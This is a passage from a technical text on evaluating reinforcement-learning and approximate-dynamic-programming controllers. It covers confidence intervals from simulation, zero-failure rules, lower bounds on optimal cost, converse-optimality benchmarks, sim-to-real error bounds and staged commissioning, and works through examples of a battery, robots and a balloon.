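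A stronger decrease condition does limit the cost. Suppose that V never becomes negative and that, at every step,

V(x) − V(x⁺) ≥ α c(x, π(x)) for some positive α.

The intermediate values of V cancel when summed over a run, so the total cost is at most V(x₀)/α. For P̂ = 9, the fit falls by 8.64x² at a step that costs 4.24x², so α is about 2.04 and the bound is 4.42x². For P̂ = 1.1, α is about 0.049 and the bound is 22.6x². Both bounds equal the actual cost because the ratio of decrease to cost is the same in every state.

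In Heydari's analysis, α is 1 − η if the controller is exactly greedy and successive fits agree. With η = 0.26, the spacecraft's cost would be at most 4.16/0.74, or about 5.6, from any start in the guaranteed region. The optimal cost from his chosen start is 4.12, so this argument could guarantee a target cost of 6 but not 5, even though the simulated controller easily met both.

A verifier can check this stronger condition in the same way as the ordinary one, but the check cannot exclude a neighbourhood of the target, because a state that settles there without reaching the target incurs a small cost at every step, and without discounting the total grows forever.

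## Offline simulation and the distance from the optimum

A simulator can test whether a controller meets a cost target without any certificate. The average total cost over many simulated runs estimates V^π(s₀), and the fitted function V̂ affects this estimate only through the actions the controller chooses. For the small battery, the price-only fit predicts a cost of €190 from an empty start at the low price. Ten simulated runs would expose the error, because their average has a 95% chance of falling within about €26 of the true €380.

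### Estimating the cost of one controller

The procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the controller, with no further learning and no exploration that the deployed version would not do.
2. Draw a starting state from the distribution that the target refers to, and a sequence of disturbances such as prices, demands or gusts.
3. Run the controller and add up the discounted costs.
4. Repeat this n times independently, then compute the mean and the standard deviation σ of the totals.
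5. Report the mean ± 1.96σ/√n, which is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

A simulated run has to end, and the costs after that point are left out. No controller for the small battery can spend more than €120 in an hour, so stopping after 100 hours omits at most 0.9^100 × €1,200, or about €0.03. With γ = 0.999, the run needs about 10,500 steps to get the same bound as a fraction of the maximum discounted cost. Leaving out costs makes the controller look cheaper than it is, so a cautious evaluator adds the largest possible omission to the estimate.

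Under the battery's optimal controller, the total cost of a run that starts with the battery empty and the price low has a standard deviation of about €39. Estimating the mean to within €1 with 95% confidence takes (1.96 × 39)² runs, or about 5,800, and each further digit of precision takes a hundred times as many. Checking that the mean is below a target can take far fewer. The true mean is €292. With a target of €300, about 200 runs give a 90% chance that the 95% upper confidence limit falls below the target. If the true mean were €299, the same test would take about 13,000 runs.

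The number of runs, unlike the size of a grid of states, does not depend on the number of state variables. A ten-variable system needs no more runs than the battery if its totals vary as much as the battery's.

The interval can still be misleading if the sample misses a rare, very expensive outcome. Suppose one run in 100,000 costs an extra €10 million. This adds €100 to the average cost, but there is a 94% chance that none of 5,800 runs includes it. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the problem if the totals have a known maximum, but its interval is wider. The optimal battery controller never spends more than €60 an hour, so its total is at most €600, and 5,800 runs then give ±€11 instead of ±€1. A controller with a good average can also do badly from a particular starting state.

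To compare two controllers, an evaluator can run both on the same starting states and disturbances, a method called common random numbers. The optimal battery controller saves an average of €88 compared with never charging. If each controller gets its own price sequence, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of €57. Sharing one sequence reduces this to €22, because an expensive sequence raises both bills, so the comparison needs about a seventh as many runs for the same precision.

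### The zero-failure rule

Some targets limit how often a run may fail. If the failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1−p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of about

p ≤ 3/n, with 95% confidence.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the limit is 0.03%, far tighter than the 1.4 percentage points that Hoeffding's inequality gives for any observed rate. But lowering the limit to one failure in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure. Only whole runs count, because the steps within a run are not independent.

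A good controller may well fail this test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing the three million runs without a failure. To have a 95% chance, its rate must be about 58 times lower than the limit. A good controller is more likely to pass a longer test that allows one failure. With one failure in n runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so 4.7 million runs would be enough. The evaluator has to fix the number of runs in advance, because anyone who restarts the count after each failure will eventually get a batch without a failure from almost any controller.

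### Simulating rare failures

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in the simulator by changing the probabilities of the disturbances, then weights the results to correct for the change. The controller stays the same, so the weights compare only the two sets of disturbance probabilities. When importance sampling is used to estimate a new controller's cost from a log, the weights instead compare the action probabilities of the new controller and the one that produced the log.

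Suppose a 20-hour run of the battery counts as a failure if the price is high in every hour. The probability of failure is 0.5^20, or about one in a million, and ordinary simulation needs about 105 million runs to estimate it with a standard error of 10%. If the simulator instead draws high prices with probability 0.9, about 12% of runs fail. Each failure gets the weight (0.5/0.9)^20, or about 0.0000078, and every other run counts as zero. The average over all runs is still an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, and about 720 runs give the same 10% precision.

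The method depends on knowing how failures happen. If 20 low prices in a row also counted as a failure, the true rate would double. The altered simulator would produce such a run with probability 0.1^20, effectively never, so the estimate would be half the true rate, with a misleadingly small standard error. For the same reason, the 3/n rule does not apply to runs with altered probabilities.

Splitting instead leaves the probabilities unchanged and divides a rare event into stages. In this example, each of four stages could be five more high prices in a row, which has a probability of 1/32. The simulator saves the runs that complete a stage, restarts many copies of each, and multiplies the success rates of the four stages, which again gives about one in a million. The user still has to know which states lie on the way to a failure.

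### Choosing the best of many controllers

When an evaluator simulates many trained controllers and keeps the best, as Bertsekas advises, the winner's estimated cost is too low on average, because a controller can win through lucky runs as well as good control. If 100 controllers all truly cost €380 and each is estimated from 100 separate runs, with a standard error of about €4, the lowest estimate will average about €370.

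Failure tests have the same problem. A controller that fails in 0.5% of runs has only a 0.7% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. But among 100 such controllers, there is a 49% chance that at least one will, and the 3/n rule would then wrongly put its failure rate below 0.3%.

The simplest remedy is to choose a controller on one set of runs and report its cost from a fresh set. The alternative is to apply a stricter limit to every candidate. For m candidates, the zero-failure limit becomes ln(20m)/n, which is 7.6/n for 100 candidates, so each needs about two and a half times as many runs as a single candidate would. Retraining a controller after it fails a test creates another candidate.

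### Lower bounds from the Bellman inequality

Simulation gives the controller's actual cost but not its performance loss. A cost of €380 could come from a poor controller or from a problem whose optimal cost is high. Since V* is unknown, bounding the loss from above requires a lower bound on the optimal cost.

Let TV be the result of one Bellman update of V, with the minimum over actions. If

V(s) ≤ (TV)(s) in every state,

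then V lies at or below V* everywhere. The proof takes one line. Updating a larger function never gives a smaller result, so V ≤ TV ≤ T(TV) ≤ …, and repeated updates converge to V*. Therefore

V^π(s) − V*(s) ≤ V^π(s) − V(s),

where simulation supplies the first term on the right. To allow for sampling error, the evaluator uses the upper end of the confidence interval.

Subtracting δ/(1−γ) from any fitted function gives a lower bound on the optimal cost, where δ is the function's largest Bellman error. For the battery's price-only fit, δ is €30 and δ/(1−γ) is €300, so the lower bound from an empty start at the low price is 190 − 300 = −€110. This bound is useless because the site never earns money, so its cost is already known to be at least zero.

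Linear programming can find better lower bounds on the optimal cost. It maximises a weighted sum of V's values subject to the inequality, which becomes one linear constraint for each state and action. Suppose V stores one number for an empty battery and one for a full battery, whatever the price. The largest values that satisfy every constraint are €200 for empty and €180 for full. A controller that never charges costs €380, so its loss is at most €380 − €200 = €180. The true loss is €88.

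The best lower bound does not necessarily produce the best controller. The table compares the greedy controllers for two functions that both satisfy the inequality.

| V when empty / full | Lower bound from empty, low price | Greedy controller's actual cost | Proven limit on its loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €200 / €180 | €200 | €380 | €180 | €88 |
| €166 / €140 | €166 | €292 | €126 | €0 |

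The first function is closer to V* in every state, but it values a stored unit at only €20, or €18 after discounting, which is less than the €20 it costs to charge. Beuchat, Georghiou and Lygeros (2016) make the same point more generally in *Performance guarantees for model-based Approximate Dynamic Programming in continuous spaces*: linear programming finds the function below V* that is closest to it under the chosen weights, but this closeness alone does not show how well the greedy controller performs.

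Beuchat and colleagues also use a weaker condition, V ≤ T^M V, where T^M means M updates in a row. More functions satisfy it, and each still gives a lower bound. As M grows, the best bound from the two-number function approaches the exact €292, but each update adds functions and constraints to the optimisation problem.

### Learning better functions for the bound

In *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning*, Fathi and Lee (2026) raise the bound by adding features. They solve the linear program, apply one Bellman update to the solution, add the result as a new feature and solve again. The updated function also satisfies the inequality and is at least as high as the old one, so the weighted average of the bound cannot fall. They prove that the solutions converge to V* when there are finitely many states and every constraint is enforced.

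On the small battery, the method starts from the two-number function and a bound of €200. The first added feature lets the value of an empty battery depend on the price, and the bound rises to €220. The greedy controller is now optimal, although the proven limit on its loss is still €72. The second feature does the same for a full battery. The function can now represent any table of four values, so the bound reaches €292 and the limit on the loss falls to zero.

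Fathi and Lee tested the method on ordering perishable stock and on admitting customers to a service system with limited capacity. They report the largest Bellman error divided by 1−γ, as a multiple of the average fitted value. When every constraint holds, this quantity bounds both the value error and the greedy controller's loss. The table gives averages over groups of problems.

| Problem | Constraints enforced | Learned features | Features chosen by experts | Random hinge features |
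|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perishable stock, 4 or 5 state variables | All | 0.0000002 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Service system, 3 or 4 customer classes | All | 0.001 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Perishable stock, 11 or 16 state variables | Sample | 0.00003 | 25 | 58 |
| Service system, 8 or 10 customer classes | Sample | 0.00002 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

A figure of 3.6 allows a loss of up to 3.6 times the average fitted cost, so the expert-chosen features guarantee very little in the stock problem. The learned features limit the loss to almost zero in the first two rows.

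The results in the last two rows are much weaker evidence, although they look equally good. These problems have too many states and actions to enforce every constraint, so Fathi and Lee enforced only a sample, including those for 50,000 random state-action pairs. A function that satisfies only a sample of the constraints may exceed V*. They also measured the Bellman error only on a chosen set of states and actions.

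Omitting a single constraint can make the lower bound invalid. If the linear program for the battery uses a full table of four values but omits the constraint for charging an empty battery at the low price, it returns €380 as the "lower bound" for that state, and a site that never charges appears to have no loss. Simulating a controller that does charge would reveal the mistake, because its cost of €292 is below the supposed minimum.

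Fathi and Lee prove that the sampled version stops after finitely many rounds, under further assumptions, but they describe this as a result about the stopping rule and not about the quality of the solution. They also bound the average Bellman error that remains. Their bound has three parts:

- the error on the chosen states, which further training reduces;
- the largest positive error elsewhere, multiplied by the weight of the states outside the chosen set;
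- a term for violated constraints that the sample missed, which shrinks as the sample grows.

The second part is usually the largest, and more training does not reduce it. Fathi and Lee therefore call the bound "diagnostic rather than tight". It shows where the approximation needs more checking. Covering more states would tighten the bound, but the method uses a small set to limit computation.

*How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be? (2026)* applies a related lower bound to power grids that host AI data centres, with similar limitations. The paper proves a finite-sample version of the bound, but that version is too loose to be informative when one of the method's parameters is small. In the power-grid application, the lower bound depends on a curvature condition that the study verified only at a finite set of states and in a layer near the final time.

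### Optimising with hindsight

A second kind of lower bound comes from giving the controller information it could not have. *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games (2014)* describes the method and credits it to Brown, Smith and Sun and, independently, to Rogers. The evaluator draws a complete sequence of disturbances, finds in hindsight the lowest-cost plan for that sequence, and averages the costs over many sequences. No real controller can do better on average, because a planner who sees the future could always copy its actions.

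For the small battery, this gives €286.50, the cost of the perfect-foresight schedule. No controller can achieve that cost, but it is a very good lower bound. It limits the loss to at most €5.50 for the optimal controller and €93.50 for the controller that never charges, whose true losses are zero and €88, respectively.

Where foresight is worth more, the bound is looser. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds (2017)* describes the usual improvement, a penalty for using future information. For any function W of the state, the hindsight planner minimises

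Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) − Σ γ^(t+1) [ W(s_{t+1}) − E W(s_{t+1}) ],

where the expectation uses only what a real controller would know at step t. For a real controller, each bracket averages zero, so the penalty does not change its expected cost. The planner's average therefore remains a lower bound, whatever W is. If W is V*, rearranging the sum shows that no plan costs less than V*(s₀) on any sequence, and the optimal controller's actions achieve exactly that. The bound is then exact.

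The battery shows how the penalty cancels the advantage of foresight. Suppose the battery is empty and the price is low.

- If the next price is high, charging now costs €20 and saves €54 after discounting. With W = V*, the penalty for charging is €18, which leaves a net gain of €16.
- If the next price is low, waiting an hour to charge would save €2. The penalty term now gives a credit of €18 for charging at once, so charging is again better by €16.

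The advantage is €16 either way, equal to the action gap for this state, so knowing the next price does not change the planner's decision.

In practice W has to be an approximation. *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs (2020)* builds the penalty from an approximate value function and treats a small gap between the controller's cost and the lower bound as proof that the controller is nearly optimal. A large gap is ambiguous because either the controller or the bound may be poor.

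W can be very inaccurate and still give a good bound. One sweep of value iteration from zero leaves the battery's values far too low, but the penalty built from them gives an average bound of exactly €292. The penalty depends on how the next price changes the advantage of a full battery, and one sweep computes that change correctly. The price-only fit doesn't improve the bound, because its penalty is the same for every action.

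The evaluator must solve each hindsight problem exactly or replace its cost with a proven lower bound. A suboptimal plan costs more than the best one, so the average could be above V*. Finding the best plan is easy for a battery with a few charge levels but can be hard when many decisions interact.

### Benchmarks with a known optimum

Researchers can avoid the need for a lower bound by choosing the optimal value function first and building the system to match. This approach is called converse optimality. A one-variable example shows how it works. Suppose the designer wants V*(x) to be 2x² plus a constant, with γ = 0.9 and a cost of x² + u² per step. The system will have the form x⁺ = f(x) + u + w, where w is random noise with mean zero, and the designer has to find f. After minimising over u, the Bellman equation reduces to

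2x² = x² + 0.643 f(x)²,

so f(x) must be 1.247x or −1.247x. The optimal controller in the first case is u = −0.802x.

The sign of f can differ from state to state. With several variables, a rotation replaces the sign, and it can also vary with the state. The designer can therefore make the dynamics strongly nonlinear while V* remains quadratic. The noise adds only a constant to V*.

Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, collect several families of such systems. For each one they check that the chosen action satisfies the Bellman equation and that no other action gives a lower total. The learning algorithm never sees V* or the optimal controller. Afterwards the evaluator simulates the learned controller for T steps and computes

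gap = ( average of [ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) + γ^T V*(s_T) ] − V*(s₀) ) / V*(s₀).

The V*(s_T) term replaces the costs after the run ends, so an optimal controller scores zero. Because V* is the cost under optimal control, the score leaves out any losses the tested controller would incur after step T.

The experiments tested five standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, A2C, SAC, TD3 and DDPG). The first three rows of the table come from *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues, 2026), which used a similar gap without the correction for later costs. The other two come from Ouerdane and colleagues. Each entry is the average extra cost as a multiple of the optimal cost, so a gap of 1 means the controller costs twice the optimum.

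| System | PPO | A2C | SAC | TD3 | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointed arm, varied starting states | 332 | 2,360 | 165 | 59 | 2,290 |
| Jointed arm, one starting state | 65 | 1,110 | 1,510 | 1,530 | 648 |
| Vehicle with delayed controls | 16 | 5,600 | 7,760 | 12,200 | 14,600 |
| Quadrotor-like system with gusts | 0.59 | 1.44 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 2.18 |
| Two-variable system with a kinked V* | 5.1 | 13.0 | 1.05 | 5.0 | 1.18 |

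An ordinary benchmark would show only which algorithm did best in each row. Ouerdane and colleagues describe PPO as near the optimum on the vehicle, but its average cost was about 17 times the optimal cost. Even the smallest gap in the table is 0.59, which means a cost 59% above the optimum and would miss any stricter target.

The ranking of the algorithms is less certain than the size of their losses. For the arm with varied starting states, the 95% intervals overlap, at 36 to 86 for TD3, 46 to 347 for SAC and 49 to 845 for PPO. On the vehicle, PPO and A2C also trained on much more simulated experience than the other three. Dividing by V* inflates the gap when the optimal cost is close to zero, so comparing rows is a poor way to judge which system is harder.

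Both papers also report regret, but the printed formula compares the immediate costs of the learned and optimal actions in the same state. The state-dependent cost cancels, leaving only the difference in control effort. By that formula, a controller that did nothing could have negative regret while the system drifted away from its target.

Ouerdane and colleagues use the kinked system to test whether abrupt changes in the best action cause trouble. They gave each algorithm only 30,000 training steps to show how efficiently it learns. They derived the optimum in continuous time but trained and tested the controllers in steps of 0.05 seconds, so the gap from the optimum includes some effect of the step size. They also state that one of the five versions of the system fails the optimality check. According to the text, the averages exclude this version, but according to the table's caption, they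 include it.

Because each system has a known optimum, researchers can pool results from many systems. Ouerdane and colleagues recount an earlier study in which PPO trained controllers for 160 unstable three-variable systems, half with one version of the routine that adjusts the network's weights and half with another. The variance of the relative cost differed between the two halves by a factor of 2.6, far more than chance would explain. A user who tested only one system could easily miss this difference in reliability.

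Constructed systems are not a random sample of real problems. In the first four rows of the table, V* is always a quadratic plus a constant, so a linear approximator with squares and products of the state variables as features could represent it exactly. The neural networks did not have this structure built in, and a designer who recognised it could expect much smaller losses.

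## Tests on the real system

Extra simulated runs only give a more precise estimate of the controller's cost in the simulator. In the small battery example, the simulated battery is lossless. Suppose the real one returns only 80% of the energy stored in it, so the site still has to buy a fifth of a unit, for €12, whenever it discharges at the high price. Starting empty at the low price, the optimal controller then costs about €322 on average, while the simulated average settles at €292. The controller misses a target of €300, and better training would not help because the controller is still optimal for the real battery.

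### What simulators leave out

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) traces errors in robot simulators to simplified contact physics, actuators and their power source, wrong parameters, numerical integration, and the behaviour of people nearby. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) adds actuator delays, play between gears, and parts that bend under load, all of which simulators capture only partly.

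A short delay can destabilise a controller that was proved stable without it. For example, the optimal undiscounted controller for the system x⁺ = 2x + u is about u = −1.62x, which shrinks the state to 38% of its size at every step. If the command arrives one step late, the loop becomes x⁺ = 2x − 1.62 × (the previous x), and the state oscillates with swings that grow by about 27% per step. No fixed multiple of the delayed state stabilises this system.

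*Physical AI* (2026) recommends finding the source of a mismatch between the simulator and the machine before changing anything. Engineers can replay the same sequence of commands on both and compare the responses, and they can measure the delay from sensor to actuator. Replaying fixed commands makes the cause easier to isolate because the controller is out of the loop. However, this test doesn't show how errors build up once the controller reacts to them, and feedback amplifies every kind of mismatch.

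Training on the machine itself avoids some of these errors. In *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026), a controller trained on the real actuator tracked three of four reference signals with 12 to 14% less error than one trained only in simulation. On the fourth, a 0.5 Hz signal, the two had similar errors, and a simple controller with fixed gains beat both.

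### Adding model error to value error

A greedy controller that relies on a simulator's costs and probabilities has two sources of error, the simulator and V̂. Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, bound their combined effect. Let V̂ be within ε of V* in every state, and let the simulator's immediate costs be within κ of the true ones. For each state and action, add up the absolute differences between the simulated and true probabilities of every next state, and let α be the largest such sum. Their proof gives

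loss ≤ [ 2γε + 2κ + γα (V*max − V*min) ] / (1−γ),

where V*max and V*min are the highest and lowest optimal costs of any state. (They state the theorem with a single α that limits both kinds of simulator error.) The first two terms are Singh and Yee's. The third is new. Wrong probabilities can change the expected cost after an action by at most α/2 times the range of V*, and they can flatter the chosen action while penalising the optimal one, which doubles the effect.

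Suppose the battery's simulator uses a 55% chance of a low price instead of 50%. Then α is 0.1, and V* has a range of €76. Even with exact costs and V̂ = V*, the bound allows a loss of €68. The actual loss is zero, because the greedy controller keeps charging unless the simulator's chance of a low price is above 94%.

Errors in the predicted cost of a fixed controller can build up over time. For example, a machine might cost nothing until a fault occurs and €1 per step forever after. The fault has a 1% chance of occurring at each step, but the simulator leaves it out. At γ = 0.99, the simulated cost is zero and the real cost is about €50, half the cost of a machine that was faulty from the start. At γ = 0.999, the real cost is €909 out of a possible €1,000.

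Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that this is the worst case. If every step costs between €0 and €1, the immediate costs are exact and the simulator misplaces at most a share δ of the probability at each step, then

error in predicted cost ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−δ)).

Lobel and Parr's proof tracks how much the simulated and real distributions of states still overlap. Each step preserves at least a share 1−δ of the overlap, so at δ = 1% half of it may be gone after 69 steps. The older version of the result, the simulation lemma, adds the same amount of error at every step, so its total for misplaced probability eventually exceeds 1. At γ = 0.999 it allows an error of €9,990, ten times the largest possible cost. Lobel and Parr show that a controller that is optimal in the simulator can lose, on the real system, at most twice their bound.

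For machines with continuous states, how fast the error grows depends on whether the system pulls nearby states together or pushes them apart. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the multi-step error as roughly εL^H/(L−1), where ε is now the error of a one-step prediction, H is the number of steps, and L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two states. With a one-step error of 1 mm, the prediction may be more than a metre off after 50 steps if L = 1.1, but the total error never exceeds 10 mm if L = 0.9. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert and Pister (2022) compared the effects of the system, the data and the training method on simulated and real data, and found that the system's dynamics had the largest effect.

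Simulator error limits the benefit of planning further ahead. Bhardwaj and colleagues' second theorem covers a controller that plans H steps in the simulator and uses V̂ only at the end. With γ = 0.99, ε = €1, exact costs between €0 and €1 per step, and α = 0.001, the bound on the loss is €208 for one step, €20 for 20 steps and €16 for 50, but rises to €23 for 200. Their proof assumes that the controller completes each plan before making a new one.

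### What a few dozen trials prove

All these bounds need a limit on the simulator's error, which only measurements on the real system can provide. These measurements can also check the target directly, but there are rarely many of them. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Binary Success* that studies of robot manipulation often run only 10 to 60 trials, and that many do not report whether their comparisons are statistically valid.

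By the zero-failure rule, a controller that completes 60 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 4.9%, at 95% confidence. With only ten such trials, the upper limit is 26%. A single failure in the 60 trials raises the limit from 4.9% to 7.7%. Comparing controllers is even harder. If one succeeds in 54 of 60 trials and another in 48 of 60, the 95% interval for the difference in their success rates is about −3 to 23 percentage points, so the second may be just as good.

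Slow systems have the same problem even with continuous measurements. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran two heating controllers for a month each in an occupied house (*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*). After correction for the weather, the learned controller used 20.9% less heat-pump energy than a constant temperature setting would have, with a 95% interval of 2.6% to 38.3%. A month was enough to show that it saved energy, but not that it saved at least 10%.

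### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

An imperfect simulator can still make real trials more informative. For the battery with 80% efficiency, suppose the operator runs the controller for 100 hours, records the prices, and replays them in the lossless simulator. The two bills differ only by the discounted €12 for each discharge. This difference averages €29.70 with a standard deviation of about €6, while the real bills have a standard deviation of €38, mostly because prices vary.

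Twenty such runs take 83 days, and the real bills alone then give the mean to within about €17. Adding the average difference between the real and simulated bills to a very precise simulated mean gives an estimate to within about €3. Real bills alone would need about 36 times as many runs to match that precision.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply this idea to robots under the name SureSim:

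1. Draw n + N test situations from the range the robot should handle, such as objects and starting positions.
2. Build a simulated copy of each one and run the controller in all of them.
3. Pick n situations at random and run the controller there on the real robot too.
4. Average the real score minus the simulated score over these n pairs. This estimates the simulator's bias.
5. Add the estimated bias to the average of all the simulated scores.

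In symbols, with Y for real scores and f for simulated ones,

estimate = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) over the pairs + (1/(n+N)) Σ fᵢ over all situations.

SureSim then computes a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials, assuming only that the scores have known limits and all the situations are independent draws from the same distribution. An inaccurate simulator widens the interval, but the interval still contains the true mean with the stated probability.

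Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that had to pick up about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box. Each attempt received a score from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success). One controller had learned from 200 demonstrations with a tomato. The other was π₀, a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects. Neither controller acts greedily on a value function, but the method uses only the scores, so it works for any controller.

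With the tomato-trained controller, 60 real trials averaged 0.246, while simulated trials averaged 0.188 for the same objects and 0.174 for 700 others. The simulator's average was therefore 0.058 too low on the shared objects, and adding this bias to the average for the other 700 gives a corrected estimate of about 0.233. The table shows how the benefit of this correction depended on how closely individual real and simulated trials matched.

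| Controller and test | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the difference | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato-trained, many objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π₀, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

Simulation helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. In the last row, the robot almost always succeeded, with an average score of 0.983. The simulator could not predict its few failures, so subtracting the simulated score only added noise. A pilot set of pairs can show whether a large simulation would help.

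The savings are also smaller than one would expect from the variances. In very large samples, halving the variance would halve the number of trials needed, but with 60 trials the guaranteed interval narrowed only from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulation could not narrow it further, because the remaining uncertainty came from the real trials. To make the simulated scores match the real ones more closely, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in the real and simulated versions of a trial and averaged the simulated score over many slightly different starting positions.

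A more serious concern is that the extra simulated situations may not resemble the real ones. The 2,100 additional objects in the π₀ tests came from a digital library instead of the robot's own collection. In the test with four positions, the simulated score was 0.820 on the real robot's objects and 0.772 on the library objects. This difference lowers the corrected estimate to about 0.78, although the real average was 0.825. If the library objects are harder, the interval applies to a different mix of objects from the one used in the real tests.

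SureSim's saving depends on how well the simulator predicts the individual trials of a single controller, so a high correlation between controllers' average results is not enough either. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a learned video simulator predicted the success rates of six robot controllers with a correlation of 0.983 to the real rates, each based on 90 sessions. That makes it useful for ranking controllers, but the correlation doesn't measure how well it predicts individual trials.

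### Stopping a test early

Running a fixed number of trials is wasteful if the answer becomes clear halfway through. But an evaluator who recomputes an ordinary 95% interval after every trial, and stops as soon as it looks favourable, will be wrong far more than 5% of the time. Sequential tests account for this repeated checking.

Snyder and colleagues' method, N-SCORE, compares a new controller with an old one by keeping a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials with scores r_new and r_old between 0 and 1, it updates

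X ← X × [ 1 + ξ (r_new − r_old) ],

where ξ, between 0 and 1, is a stake chosen before the trials. The update works like a bet on the new controller. If that controller is no better on average, the bet has no expected gain, and the chance that X ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every pair and declare the new controller better once X reaches 20. With ξ = 0.5, eight clear wins in a row are enough. With ξ = 1, five are enough, but one clear loss sets X to zero for good. N-SCORE adjusts the stake as results come in.

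The 5% is the chance of a favourable verdict when the new controller is no better. The paper instead states its theorem as the chance that the controller is no better given a favourable verdict, which the proof does not establish.

Snyder and colleagues applied their test to existing data comparing a pretrained robot controller with controllers trained from scratch. Each controller had 50 trials on each of five real-robot tasks and 200 on each of five simulated tasks. The table gives the number of trials each method would have needed. If a method was inconclusive on a task, the count includes all of that task's trials.

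| Method and score | Real robots, out of 500 | Simulation, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| STEP, success or failure | 376 | 1,280 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 286 | 598 |
| WSR, an older general method, partial credit | 260 | 604 |

Most of the improvement came from giving partial credit for completed subtasks. With these scores, N-SCORE reached a conclusion on the apple-cutting task after 29 trials per controller, while STEP, the best method for plain success or failure, had reached none after 50. N-SCORE did no better than the older method on these real robots, but it did better on harder comparisons. To compare the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and DDPG on a simulated inverted pendulum, N-SCORE needed 267 runs per controller and the older method needed 677.

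Partial credit may not measure what the target requires. A controller may complete more subtasks on average and still fail the whole task as often as before. Showing that a controller outperforms another also does not prove that it meets a limit.

The same kind of bet can test a limit directly. A test to show that a failure rate is below 10% multiplies X by 1.08 after each success and by 0.28 after each failure. If the true rate is exactly 10%, this bet has no expected gain. X reaches 20 after 39 successes without a failure, or after 56 successes and one failure. The zero-failure rule needs only 29 trials, but a single failure ends that test unsuccessfully, whereas the sequential test can continue.

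*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines this approach with simulator corrections so that an evaluator can run fewer real trials. All these guarantees assume independent trials under unchanged conditions. They no longer hold if the robot's gripper wears out during the test or the operator resets the scene more carefully after a failure.

### Commissioning in stages

Engineers usually increase a new controller's authority in steps, because a first trial at full power would put the plant at risk before they had any evidence from running it.

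| Stage | What runs | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware in the loop | The real control computer and its interfaces, connected to a simulated plant | Missed deadlines, wrong units, lost signals | Errors in the plant model |
| Shadow running | The old controller runs the plant while the new one computes actions that nobody carries out | Faulty inputs, forbidden or erratic actions | What the new actions would lead to |
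| Limited operation | The new controller acts within a narrow range, with a fallback ready | Actual costs and responses in that range | Behaviour outside the range |
| Full operation | The new controller acts across the intended range | Actual costs in the conditions that occur | Rare conditions and later changes |

Shadow running has the same weakness as off-policy evaluation. If the old controller never charges the battery, the records don't show that the battery loses a fifth of its energy.

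Engineers can test a controller on several models of the plant before any of these stages. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026), researchers trained a controller for a fusion device on a model reconstructed from one experiment, then froze the controller and tested it on that model and three others. It recovered from the initial offset within 10 to 19 milliseconds on all four before the researchers used it on the device.

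The evaluator has to set stop criteria before the trial begins, or there will be pressure to explain away a bad result. Some criteria are physical limits, such as a maximum temperature or a minimum distance from an obstacle, and these stop the trial immediately. Others are based on performance. The evaluator can run the betting test with the two controllers' roles reversed and end the trial if it shows that the new controller is worse.

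A fallback controller must be able to recover from the state in which it takes over. In the system x⁺ = 2x + u, now with u limited to between −1 and 1, no controller can bring the state back once it is more than 1 from the target. The state x = 0.1 looks safe, but a single wrong action, u = 1, moves it to 1.2. A monitor that checks only the current state switches too late, so it has to check where the proposed action would lead, which also requires a model. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour and note that formal checks hold only where their state estimates and physical assumptions fit the task. Human supervisors can also take over, but continuous supervision is expensive, and they must act before the failure occurs.

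The trial tests the fallback together with the learned controller. If the fallback takes over in a third of all hours, the measured cost is that of the two combined, and leaving those hours out would make the learned controller look better than it is.

Loon, an Alphabet company that provided internet access from stratospheric balloons, followed a similar sequence with a controller that used a form of Q-learning. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes training on tens of millions of simulated flight hours and a safety layer around the network. In July 2019, one balloon flew above Peru with the learned controller while a nearby balloon used the conventional one. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout.

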